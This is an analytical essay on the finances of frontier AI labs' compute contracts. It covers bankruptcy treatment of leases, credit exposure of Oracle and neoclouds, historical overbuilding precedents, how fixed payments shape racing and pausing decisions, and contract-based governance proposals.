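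A US lab that found no other solution would most likely file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. Filing stops most creditors from collecting what the company already owes them. Managers usually stay in charge, so customers might notice little difference at first.

Section 365 of the Code then gives the company, called the debtor, a choice about its leases and its executory contracts, which broadly means contracts under which both sides still have substantial work to do. With the court's approval, the debtor can:

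- **Assume the contract.** It keeps the whole contract, including the terms it dislikes. It must pay what it owes or show that it soon will, and show that it can keep its future promises.
- **Reject the contract.** The law treats this as a breach that happened just before the bankruptcy. The supplier can stop supplying and claim damages, but it usually ranks with other unsecured creditors and may receive only a fraction of its claim.

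The debtor can also assume a contract and sell it to another company, generally even if the contract forbids the sale. A lab with a cheap five-year contract could therefore raise money by selling it during a shortage. Clauses that end a contract because the customer has gone bankrupt are also mostly unenforceable.

Suppose a lab goes bankrupt and rejects a contract under which it still has to pay a cloud company $100 billion. The cloud company rents the capacity to others for $60 billion and has a claim for the remaining $40 billion. If unsecured creditors get 25 cents on the dollar, it receives $10 billion on that claim, for a total of $70 billion. Before the bankruptcy, the cloud company would have done better to accept any new deal that reliably gave it more than $70 billion. This is why large customers in trouble often manage to renegotiate without filing for bankruptcy.

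The debtor must normally decide within 120 days whether to keep or reject a building lease. The court can extend this deadline by 90 days, and the debtor has to keep paying rent in the meantime. For other contracts, it can usually wait until the court approves its reorganisation plan, but it must generally start paying rent on leased equipment 60 days after filing.

An exception in Section 365 bars a debtor from assuming a contract to lend it money or give it similar financial help. Broadcom's promise to accept notes instead of rent probably falls under this exception, so Anthropic would lose that source of credit in bankruptcy.

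### The cap on a landlord's claim

Section 502(b)(6) limits how much a landlord can claim when a bankrupt tenant ends a lease of real property, meaning land or buildings. On the most common reading, and leaving out rent the tenant already owed, the limit is

cap = yearly rent × the larger of 1 and 0.15 × T, but never more than 3 × yearly rent

where T is the number of years left. Anthropic's 20-year lease from TeraWulf in Kentucky averages $950 million a year. If Anthropic went bankrupt at the start of the lease, TeraWulf could claim at most three years' rent, or $2.85 billion out of $19 billion. With ten years left, it could claim about $1.4 billion out of $9.5 billion. It would then probably receive only part of that claim.

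Some courts apply the 15% to the remaining rent instead of the remaining time. A landlord gets more under that method if the rent rises each year, as it does in some of Anthropic's agreements.

The cap may not cover much of what a frontier lab owes:

- **Cloud contracts.** These are mainly contracts for services, so the cap probably doesn't apply to Anthropic's minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The supplier's claim is still smaller if it can rent the capacity to someone else.
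- **Chip leases.** Chips aren't real property, so Broadcom's claim for five years of rent would have no such limit.
- **Power contracts.** A promise to buy electricity or pay for a gas plant is also outside the cap unless a court treats it as part of the rent for a building.
- **Mixed contracts.** A data-centre agreement may combine a building, power, cooling and staff. A court would have to decide how much of it is a lease of real property.
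- **Guarantees by other companies.** The cap limits what a landlord can claim from a bankrupt tenant. A solvent company that guaranteed the lease could still have to pay the full loss.

A court might also treat a chip lease as a purchase on credit if the lab can't cancel it and it lasts as long as the chips' economic life. The lab then couldn't reject it as a lease, and the lessor would have a secured claim up to the chips' current value and an unsecured claim for the rest. Who gets paid in a bankruptcy could therefore depend on whether chips last three years or six, which is disputed.

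These rules make long building leases less dangerous to a failing lab than their totals suggest, but more dangerous to the companies that lend against them. If the tenant goes bankrupt and nobody has guaranteed the lease, a lender that counted on 20 years of rent is left relying on a claim for at most three years' worth.

### Oracle

Oracle would lose more than most suppliers if OpenAI failed. Dubitsky calculated in *AI Patient Zero* (2026) that about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion of contracted future revenue, or roughly $300 billion, depends on OpenAI. Oracle has $125.3 billion of debt and $288 billion of data-centre leases that haven't started, according to CFi.CN's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026). It would still owe this money if OpenAI stopped paying.

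Investors have become much more worried that Oracle will default on its debt. A credit default swap pays out if a borrower defaults, so its price rises when investors think default is more likely. On 4 December 2026, after the report on OpenAI's revenue, the price of five-year protection on Oracle reached a record 384.87 basis points, up from less than 60 a year earlier. At that price, insuring $10 million of debt costs about $385,000 a year. BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* also noted that Oracle's shares fell 7.8% that day and that S&P rates its debt one notch above junk.

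If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, the swap price of 3.85% a year implies about a 6.4% chance of default each year, or 27% over five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers charge extra for taking the risk and because such swaps can be hard to trade.

Dubitsky goes further, arguing that Oracle's rating should be six notches lower. His warning about Oracle's debts is reasonable, but OpenAI's payments fall mostly in later years. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨甲骨文信用風險指標升至新高 股價瀉逾9%* found little risk to Oracle's sales over the next 12 months but more doubt about its target of $225 billion for fiscal 2030.

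If Oracle failed, its landlords and their lenders could lose money too. The cap on lease claims would apply to Oracle's data-centre leases. For leases with between about seven and 20 years left, it limits claims to the rent for 15% of the remaining time. On $288 billion of such leases with level rents, landlords could claim only about $43 billion. Dubitsky cites reports that an $18 billion loan for Jupiter, a data centre in New Mexico, has already traded at about 90 cents on the dollar.

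### Neoclouds, lenders and chip makers

Neoclouds have fewer ways to absorb a loss than Oracle or Amazon. They often borrow at high rates against a few contracts, and one large tenant can account for most of a company's future revenue. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that investors were buying protection in October against a default by CoreWeave as well as Oracle.

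The first vehicle that buys TPUs for Anthropic shows how a loss would pass from one investor to the next. It has $30 billion of senior notes, $4.5 billion of junior notes and $0.8 billion of equity. Suppose Anthropic defaulted just after the vehicle had installed all the machines, and the vehicle sold them for $20 billion:

1. The owners would lose their $0.8 billion.
2. Junior noteholders would lose their $4.5 billion.
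3. Senior noteholders would receive the $20 billion from the sale.
4. Broadcom would pay the remaining $10 billion under its guarantee, so the senior noteholders would lose nothing.

Broadcom would probably have to make similar payments for its larger second vehicle at the same time.

Nvidia would face losses on its OpenAI shares, on its guarantee for the Ohio site, and perhaps on chips and parts it had ordered for future sales. Huxiu reported that on 25 November S&P put Nvidia's credit rating on watch for a possible downgrade. On 4 December, Nvidia disclosed a material weakness in its financial controls and said it would miss the deadline for its quarterly report. Nvidia is still extremely profitable, but these problems make its guarantees look a little less secure than they did in August.

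Losses would also reach people who have never bought shares in an AI company. Insurers hold some of the notes. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found that one investment fund had about 18% of its assets in Anthropic before the company went public, and many other funds held smaller stakes.

Late-2026 coverage of the AI companies' finances reports falling bond prices and relaxed loan conditions, but no default by a frontier lab, Oracle or CoreWeave. Smaller developers may have missed payments without attracting much attention.

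### Gas pipelines in the 1980s

US gas pipeline companies are the closest precedent for a lab that has promised to buy too much compute. In the 1970s and early 1980s, they bought gas from producers and resold it to local utilities. After serious shortages, they signed long take-or-pay contracts at high prices to avoid running out again.

Americans' gas use then fell 27%, from about 22.1 trillion cubic feet in 1973 to 16.2 trillion in 1986. The average price at the well fell from $2.66 per thousand cubic feet in 1984 to $1.67 in 1987. The pipelines couldn't resell all the gas they had promised to buy, and by the mid-1980s their take-or-pay liabilities had passed $10 billion.

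Most pipelines survived because producers settled for much less than the contracts promised. A producer that insisted on full payment risked years in court or bankrupting the pipeline. In 1987, the federal regulator's Order 500 also let pipelines pass on part of the cost of these settlements. A pipeline that absorbed 25% of a settlement could recover another 25% through a fixed charge to its customers and the remaining 50% through a surcharge on the gas it carried.

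Columbia Gas was the major exception. It filed for bankruptcy in July 1991, largely because of expensive gas contracts, and its pipeline company used section 365 to reject thousands of them. Columbia kept operating and left bankruptcy in 1995.

The pipelines' experience suggests that renegotiation is more likely than bankruptcy, even when the liabilities are huge. But unlike the pipelines, labs have no regulator that can make customers pay for unused chips, and their customers can switch to a competitor. Suppliers of compute also have less time than gas producers did, because an idle chip loses value every month, whereas a producer could leave unsold gas in the ground and sell it later.

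### Fibre networks from 2000 to 2002

The fibre-optic boom is a better precedent for the neoclouds and other companies that borrow to build. Telecoms companies raised enormous sums in the late 1990s to lay cable, expecting internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. Several companies built along the same routes, and better equipment let each fibre carry far more data. By 2002, customers were probably using less than 5% of the long-distance fibre in the United States.

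Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, listing $22.4 billion of assets and $12.4 billion of debts. An investor from Singapore later bought 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million, which valued all its shares at about $407 million, less than 2% of the assets it had listed. WorldCom's bankruptcy that July, with about $107 billion of assets and $41 billion of debt, was the largest in US history at the time. Accounting fraud had hidden WorldCom's financial condition, so overbuilding was only part of the cause.

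The networks kept running under new owners, and cheap fibre helped later internet companies grow. Cheap compute might similarly help AI users after a crash. But the investors who paid for that compute would do worse than the buyers of old fibre did, because fibre can last for decades, while chips may be worth using for only about five years.

AI companies have been using nearly all the chips they can get, whereas most of the fibre had never carried any traffic. This difference favours today's investors, but the comparison will become more worrying if a large share of the capacity due in 2027 and 2028 opens without customers.

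### Whether suppliers could find new tenants

A lab's failure would do much less damage if its suppliers could quickly rent the capacity to someone else, which should be easier while compute is scarce. Mark Moerdler, a Bernstein analyst, made a version of this argument about OpenAI's suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He saw limited near-term risk for the large clouds, but thought companies that mainly rent out compute would be more exposed if the shortage eased, because they rely on expensive financing and continued demand.

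The size of the market supports his view. OpenAI used about 11% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the total keeps tripling each year, the industry will add that much capacity in about five weeks. Other companies could probably absorb OpenAI's chips fairly quickly if their own demand kept growing at the same rate.

Whether suppliers could find new tenants therefore depends largely on why the lab failed. If OpenAI ran out of money because its customers had moved to Anthropic and Google, those companies would need more chips to serve them and might want OpenAI's. In October, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion while OpenAI's stayed flat, which fits this case. If businesses instead decided that AI wasn't worth its price, every lab would have spare capacity at once and suppliers would struggle to find new tenants.

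Suppliers could also lose money even if they found new customers. If Oracle had to rent out OpenAI's capacity for 30% less, it would lose an average of $18 billion a year. It would also have to find customers willing to spend $42 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's compute bill at its third-quarter rate.

The shortage may already be easing. In early December The Information reported that unsold servers and falling rental rates were testing demand for Nvidia's chips. This weakens the argument that suppliers could easily replace a tenant as large as OpenAI, especially from 2028, when most of the labs' largest payments have yet to come due. It doesn't yet mean the industry has built too much, because rents can fall from very high levels and still be profitable.

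## How fixed payments change a lab's choices in the race

A lab's compute bill can affect what it builds, tests and sells long before the lab risks bankruptcy. Large commitments could make it race harder because it may as well use chips it has paid for, it needs revenue by the dates its payments fall due, and its owners don't bear the whole loss if a gamble fails. But they also use up money and credit that the lab could otherwise spend on going faster.

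### Chips a lab has already paid for

Suppose a lab is considering a three-month training run on 100,000 chips. At $5.27 per chip-hour, SpaceX's June price to Anthropic, the run would cost about $1.15 billion. If the lab hasn't ordered the chips, it has to decide whether the new model is worth that much. But if it already owes the money under a take-or-pay contract and would otherwise leave the chips idle, the run costs it almost nothing extra, so even a small expected gain justifies going ahead.

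Chips that would otherwise sit idle are the extreme case. If the lab could rent them out at half price, the run would cost about $580 million in lost rent. If customers were waiting for capacity, the run would cost whatever they would have paid. Anthropic took in nearly $7 for each dollar it spent serving customers in the first half of 2026, so training could be very expensive even on chips it had already paid for. Fixed payments probably gave labs only a weak incentive to train in 2026, when they were short of compute.

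The effect of fixed payments would be stronger in a slump. In Amodei's toy model, a lab that attracts fewer customers than it expected moves the idle chips to research. A fall in demand could therefore give a lab more compute for its next model at a time when it badly needs a new product.

Fixed payments also make safety research cheaper, because a lab pays nothing extra to use an idle chip it has already booked. It can use the chip to test an existing model for dangerous behaviour or to train a larger one, but a lab that needs revenue has more reason to train the larger model.

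### Revenue by the due date

Kahn reported that Anthropic told investors it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Salaries create some of the same pressure, but a company can cut staff much faster than it can leave a ten-year cloud contract.

Suppose Anthropic delayed a model by three months for more testing, and this delayed all its subsequent revenue growth by three months too. If revenue would otherwise have grown 10% a quarter from its third-quarter level, the delay would reduce the next four quarters' revenue from about $87 billion to $79 billion. If a third of revenue went to other costs, Anthropic would have about $5 billion less to put toward its $70.7 billion compute bill. If revenue would otherwise have grown 47% a quarter, Anthropic would have about $42 billion less but could still pay the bill.

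A fast-growing lab loses the most by waiting, but it can also best afford the loss. The pressure not to wait is greatest on a lab that expects to barely cover its fixed payments.

A lab that delays a model release can lose financing as well as sales. For example, Google can postpone part of its promised investment in Anthropic if Anthropic misses a revenue target. A lab close to such a target has a reason to release a model this quarter instead of next, even if waiting would hardly change its revenue over several years.

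### When owners prefer a gamble

Michael Jensen and William Meckling described another problem in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. If their company owes a fixed sum, they keep everything it earns above that sum, and its lenders bear any shortfall. Once the company has borrowed, shareholders may gain by switching to a riskier plan, even one that is worth less overall.

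Suppose a lab can choose between a cautious plan that earns 70 for certain and a bold plan that earns 120 with probability 0.4 and 20 otherwise.

| | Cautious plan | Bold plan |
|---|---|---|
| Expected earnings | 70 | 60 |
| Owners' share with no debt | 70 | 60 |
| Owners' share with 60 owed | 10 | 24 |
| Lenders' share with 60 owed | 60 | 36 |

Without debt, the owners prefer the cautious plan. If they owe 60, the cautious plan leaves them 10, while the bold plan leaves them 60 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, for an average of 24. On average, the bold plan gives the owners 14 more than the cautious one and their lenders 24 less.

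The owners prefer the bold plan only if they owe more than about 37. At that debt, D, both plans are worth the same to them, since 70 − D = 0.4 × (120 − D).

Lenders can anticipate this. If they expected the bold plan, they would lend no more than 36 in return for a promise to repay 60. The owners therefore benefit from accepting conditions that stop them from gambling, which is one reason loans have covenants. A compute supplier with a take-or-pay contract has similar reasons to prefer caution, but Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, so they would profit if a gamble succeeded.

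The argument applies best to companies close to insolvency. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.4 trillion in early December, so its owners had a lot to lose. Gambling with creditors' money is more plausible as a risk in a 2028 slump than as an explanation of what labs did in 2026.

Evidence from other industries is also mixed at best. Gregor Andrade and Steven Kaplan (1998), in *How Costly Is Financial (Not Economic) Distress?*, studied 31 heavily indebted companies that got into financial trouble and found no sign that they had taken large gambles. Erik Gilje (2016) found that oil and gas companies took less risk in their drilling as their debts grew. Managers often lose their jobs when a company fails, which may make them more careful than shareholders would like.

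Anthropic's directors also have a legal duty to balance investors' returns against the interests of people the company affects and its public purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Mowshowitz is less reassured, because he sees the trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety.

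Limited liability can encourage risk even in a lab with no debt. If an AI accident did more damage than the company was worth, shareholders would lose their shares and the victims would bear the rest. Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company that can't pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). If the lab went bankrupt, large compute contracts would leave victims of such an incident worse off, because they would have to share whatever was left with the lab's suppliers.

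### Debt and competition

James Brander and Tracy Lewis applied the same reasoning to competing companies in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (1986). The owners of an indebted company care mostly about good years, because lenders take much of the loss in bad ones. If selling more pays best in good years, the company will sell more, and its competitors will respond by selling less.

Suppose two labs, A and B, have already paid for their chips and must decide how much AI service to sell. In a good year, the price per unit is 105 minus the total number of units they sell, and in a bad year it is 75 minus that total. The two are equally likely, and the labs don't know in advance which kind of year they will get.

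| | A's units | B's units | A's average earnings | B's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab has debt | 30 | 30 | 900 | 900 |
| Only A owes 700 | 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 625 |
| Both labs owe 700 | 35 | 35 | 700 | 700 |

Earnings here are before debt payments. A lab that owes 700 can't repay it in a bad year whatever it does, so its owners plan only for a good one. Labs A and B each earn more with debt than without, whatever the other does, but each earns less if both take on debt than if neither does. Customers benefit from the lower price.

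Labs might behave the same way when they choose how fast to develop their next model. If being first is worth most when demand for AI is strong, debt would make both labs hurry. In a market where extra output is most profitable in bad years, Brander and Lewis's result reverses, and debt makes companies more cautious.

### How commitments can hold a lab back

Debt can also make a company a weaker competitor. In *Capital Structure and Product-Market Competition* (1995), Judith Chevalier studied American supermarket chains that had borrowed heavily in buyouts. Rivals were more likely to enter or expand in cities where the indebted chains had a large market share, presumably because they expected weaker competition there.

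Lenders can restrict an indebted lab's further borrowing or require it to hold cash. Anthropic already keeps money in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. Even without formal limits, a lab that owes hundreds of billions of dollars has to convince each new supplier that it can pay.

Fixed payments also leave less cash for new spending. Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow* (1986) that this can be useful, because managers who have to pay out cash can't waste it on expansion. But payments under a compute contract buy capacity that a lab can use to expand, so they hold it back less than ordinary debt payments of the same size would. They mostly limit its ability to buy more compute or switch to a better chip.

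A shortage of cash can hurt safety too. Stewart Myers showed in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977) that a company with too much debt may turn down a worthwhile investment because its creditors would get the benefit. Suppose a lab is worth 70 and owes 100. Its owners could spend 10 on safety measures that would raise its value by 20, but the creditors would receive all the gain, so the owners would have no financial reason to pay for them.

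Delivery dates set a firmer limit, since a lab can't train on chips that haven't arrived. It can move chips from serving customers to training, but this adds a limited amount of compute. About 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 already went to research and other uses besides serving customers, so moving the rest to those uses would increase their compute by only about 37% and would end Anthropic's sales.

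### What a pause would cost

Anthropic owes most of its compute bill whether it pauses or not, so what it loses by pausing is whatever it would have gained by using the chips, which depends on what work it stops. The bill for the year from October 2026 is $70.7 billion, or about $194 million a day and $17.4 billion over a 90-day pause. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, it averages about $320 million a day.

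| | What stops | What can continue | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause in training** | Training of larger models | Sales, safety research and smaller experiments | The next model arrives later |
| **Pause in release** | Sales of a finished model | Sales of older models, further training and internal use | Revenue from the new model |
| **Pause in all use** | Training, sales and internal use | Payments to suppliers and staff | All revenue, and probably many customers |

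A pause in training might even save money at first. If Anthropic used its training chips to serve customers, it would need less of the short-term compute that cost it $5.0 billion in the third quarter, or about $54 million a day. Safety researchers could use some of the chips too. The lab would lose revenue later, when competitors that hadn't paused released better models and won its customers.

The cost of holding back a finished model depends on how much it would have added to sales. If the model would have raised Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by 10%, the delay would cost about $18 million a day. A lab that can't serve all its existing customers would lose less, because it has little spare capacity to sell. But the lab can still use the model internally, perhaps to develop the next one, so delaying the release may do little to slow the race.

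Stopping all use would be far more expensive. Each day, Anthropic would lose about $185 million in revenue while still owing $194 million for compute and about $62 million for other costs. The roughly $100 billion it raised by selling shares in November would last about a year. Mowshowitz estimated that it had $131 billion in cash before that sale, which might pay for a second year, but by then many customers would have switched to other providers.

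According to the blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend its two most powerful models, which were still unavailable when the post appeared later that month. Anthropic's revenue nevertheless grew by 47% in the following quarter. The post points out that withdrawing the latest model is very different from pausing work on the next one.

### A model of racing and safety

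Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the conflict between speed and safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team in their model has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a competitor's safe victory at 1 − e. The number e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds losing. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

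s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

where Δ is its lead over the second team. If the leader chose more safety than this, the second team could overtake it by taking a bigger risk, and would find that worthwhile. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

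The model doesn't include debt, but one can represent it as higher enmity, because a lab that could go bankrupt if it fell behind has more reason to mind losing than one that would only earn less. Early booking could also have the opposite effect if it gave one lab a larger lead, since that lab could then be more careful.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. If they are right, detailed disclosure of compute contracts could help investors but reduce safety.

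The model is deliberately simple. It has one race and one winner, and every improvement in safety slows a lab down. Real labs release many models, and some safety work makes a model more reliable and easier to sell. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues, studies a longer competition. It finds that teams that ignore safety win when victory can come quickly, but that the risk of setbacks matters more in a longer race. Large payments might make a lab act as if the race were short, because it has to succeed before the money is due, though neither paper tests this.

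### Evidence from the labs' decisions

There is no documented case of a frontier lab bringing forward a release, cutting safety spending or weakening a policy because of a compute payment. Anthropic has warned that it must grow quickly, and Amodei has admitted that the company struggles with commercial pressure. These statements suggest that payments may influence such decisions, but neither is about a specific decision that payments changed.

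Studies of other industries make the concern more plausible. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) examined 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) found that injuries at American companies rose with debt and after falls in cash flow. An AI lab might similarly cut safety work that doesn't bring in revenue, although testing a model is very different from maintaining an aircraft.

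Both Anthropic and OpenAI have held back models while owing large sums for compute. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic declined to release a model called Mythos to the public, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger model, "Model 2", and that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. The payments these labs owed evidently didn't force them to sell every model as soon as they could.

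These decisions are weaker evidence about the race itself. OpenAI released Astra in September, so its delay was short. An analyst told Axios that Anthropic had not committed to an internal pause and could therefore reach human-level AI first.

Public support for a slowdown also doesn't show whether compute bills made the labs less willing to slow down alone. In June Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, R&D World reported. Scientific American noted that the call came just days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares, and that sceptics saw such statements as business strategy. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

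### Anthropic's changed pause commitment

The most important policy change to examine is Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

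The old promise was less firm than it seemed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI pointed to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. They also doubted that the company would ever have paused, but still thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

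Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one year. Anthropic will delay if it has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, and it can't yet show the same. The first rule closely resembles Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result that a leader can be as cautious as its lead allows.

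In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which weakened the case for other companies or governments to act.
- The political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and government action on safety was slow.
- Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

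The policy also says that if a careful lab paused while others continued, the least careful labs would set the pace. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition". In comments to TIME reported by Semafor, an executive questioned making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

None of these explanations mentions compute contracts or payments. The policy does say that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", but that could refer to almost any cost. Williams and Freund describe a more specific problem: under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Compute bills would add to the cost of some pauses, but that is an inference, not a reason Anthropic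 gave.

There are other possible explanations. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported the change alongside the Pentagon's campaign to make Anthropic loosen its limits on military use. The two happened at about the same time, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

The dates are some evidence against the idea that existing compute bills forced the change. Anthropic's leases that hadn't yet started grew more than sixfold in the first half of 2026, and its financing agreement with Broadcom and its current minimums with Google and Amazon all took effect after the change. Anthropic may already have been negotiating some of these deals in February, and a promise to pause unilaterally would have been awkward to explain to suppliers who expected the company to keep growing. No published document shows that this influenced the decision.

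## How contracts could help labs or governments coordinate

One of Anthropic's arguments against pausing alone is that less careful labs would then set the pace. This argument is much weaker if the labs slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among AI developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no lab could risk starting one alone. Experts cited by Fortune say labs want a neutral, government-backed body that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

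Compute contracts might help with both tasks. They show, years in advance, how much capacity a lab expects to receive, and a few suppliers and lenders are party to most of them. They can also make deliveries or payments depend on what the lab does. Most of these uses are still proposals, though other industries offer precedents.

### From chips to contracts

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, explains why governments might regulate AI through its hardware. A large data centre is hard to hide, officials can count the chips in it, and a supplier can refuse to sell more. Only a few companies can make the chips. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because people can copy them.

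A month later, Heim and other co-authors proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies should act as intermediaries for regulators, much as banks check their customers for money laundering. A cloud company could secure its data centres, keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those that break the rules. To verify this, it would need to know who each customer is, how much compute they use and roughly what kind of work they run.

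That plan fits the industry of late 2026 less well. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases its own chips and puts them in buildings that other companies run, so there may be no cloud company able to monitor the work. A contract-based approach would have to include chip lessors, site developers and lenders as well as cloud companies.

More recent proposals focus on the speed of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposed three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei called for legislation that includes speed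 limits on AI's ability to improve itself, but he still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A law that followed his advice would therefore leave most chips running, which affects how much payment relief a lab would need.

### Reporting large contracts

The simplest measure would be a law requiring labs and their suppliers to report large compute contracts to a regulator. A useful report would list the companies, the site, the number of chips or megawatts, the delivery dates and the terms for ending the contract early. It could omit the price, which companies particularly want to keep secret.

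Because labs order compute so far ahead, the regulator would usually learn of a big increase at least a year before a lab could train on it. Even a report that gave only a site's power supply would help officials estimate how many chips it could hold. At the density Nvidia plans for its Portsmouth campus, a 300-megawatt site could hold about 106,000 Vera Rubin GPUs.

The United States briefly had a narrower rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large computing clusters and any training run that used more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

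Labs have begun to volunteer some information. OpenAI promised in November to publish its construction plans before it starts work on a data centre, and to stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI wants to reassure the neighbours, but the plans would also help outsiders estimate its future capacity. They wouldn't show the capacity it rents from other companies.

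Mandatory reports could still mislead a regulator. If a lab rents from Microsoft and Microsoft rents from a neocloud, all three might report the same chips, so the regulator would need the address of each site to avoid counting them more than once. A lab could also split a contract among subsidiaries to stay below the reporting threshold. Google and Meta own much of their capacity and have no cloud contract to report for it, although they do have chip orders. Existing capacity can also go to a new user with little warning, as when SpaceX began renting Colossus to Anthropic.

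Some buyers may also resell or pass on their chips. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in December about Nvidia chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress he had not known about the diversion. A contract report shows the original sale but not where the chips end up, so a regulator would need to inspect sites as well.

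Making every report public might be a mistake, because in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, labs take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. If the reports were confidential, the government would get the information without each lab learning exactly how far behind it is.

### Safety conditions in supply and loan agreements

A supplier or lender could require a lab to meet safety conditions before it receives more chips or money. The lab might have to admit outside evaluators, protect its models from theft and report serious incidents. If an evaluator found a breach, the supplier or lender could withhold the next instalment until the lab fixed the problem.

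Suppliers already use such conditions for commercial purposes, as Google and Amazon do with their promised investments in Anthropic. Since 2003, many banks have also attached environmental and social conditions to loans for large projects under the Equator Principles.

A condition has little effect if the penalty for breaking it is too small. In many sustainability-linked loans, the borrower's interest rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point or less if it misses a target. On the $34.5 billion of notes that paid for Anthropic's first TPU vehicle, an increase of a tenth of a point would add $34.5 million a year. A three-month delay to a model could cost Anthropic billions of dollars, far more than the penalty.

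Ending the contract would be too drastic, because it would destroy the income that repays the lender's loan. The lab would know this and might not take the threat seriously. A threat to withhold chips that haven't arrived is more believable, because it would hurt the lab while a supplier with a waiting list would lose very little.

Someone independent would have to judge whether the lab had met the condition. Google, for example, shouldn't decide whether its competitor Anthropic is safe enough to receive more TPUs. Outside auditors could make that judgment, and the US government is already pressing labs to use them. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House's task force on superintelligence later gave frontier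 developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

If a contract made delivery depend on the auditor's report, the supplier could enforce what is now a voluntary promise. But the two companies could amend the contract if both wanted to drop the condition. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) objected that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and the same limit applies to conditions in these contracts. A lab could also take its business to a supplier with easier terms. Safety conditions would be much stronger if a law required them in every large contract and let a regulator enforce them.

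### Limits on capacity growth

A government could also limit how fast a lab's compute grows. The SAFE AI Act, a bill under discussion in the US Congress, would give this power to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier models. Compute is probably the easiest of those inputs to measure.

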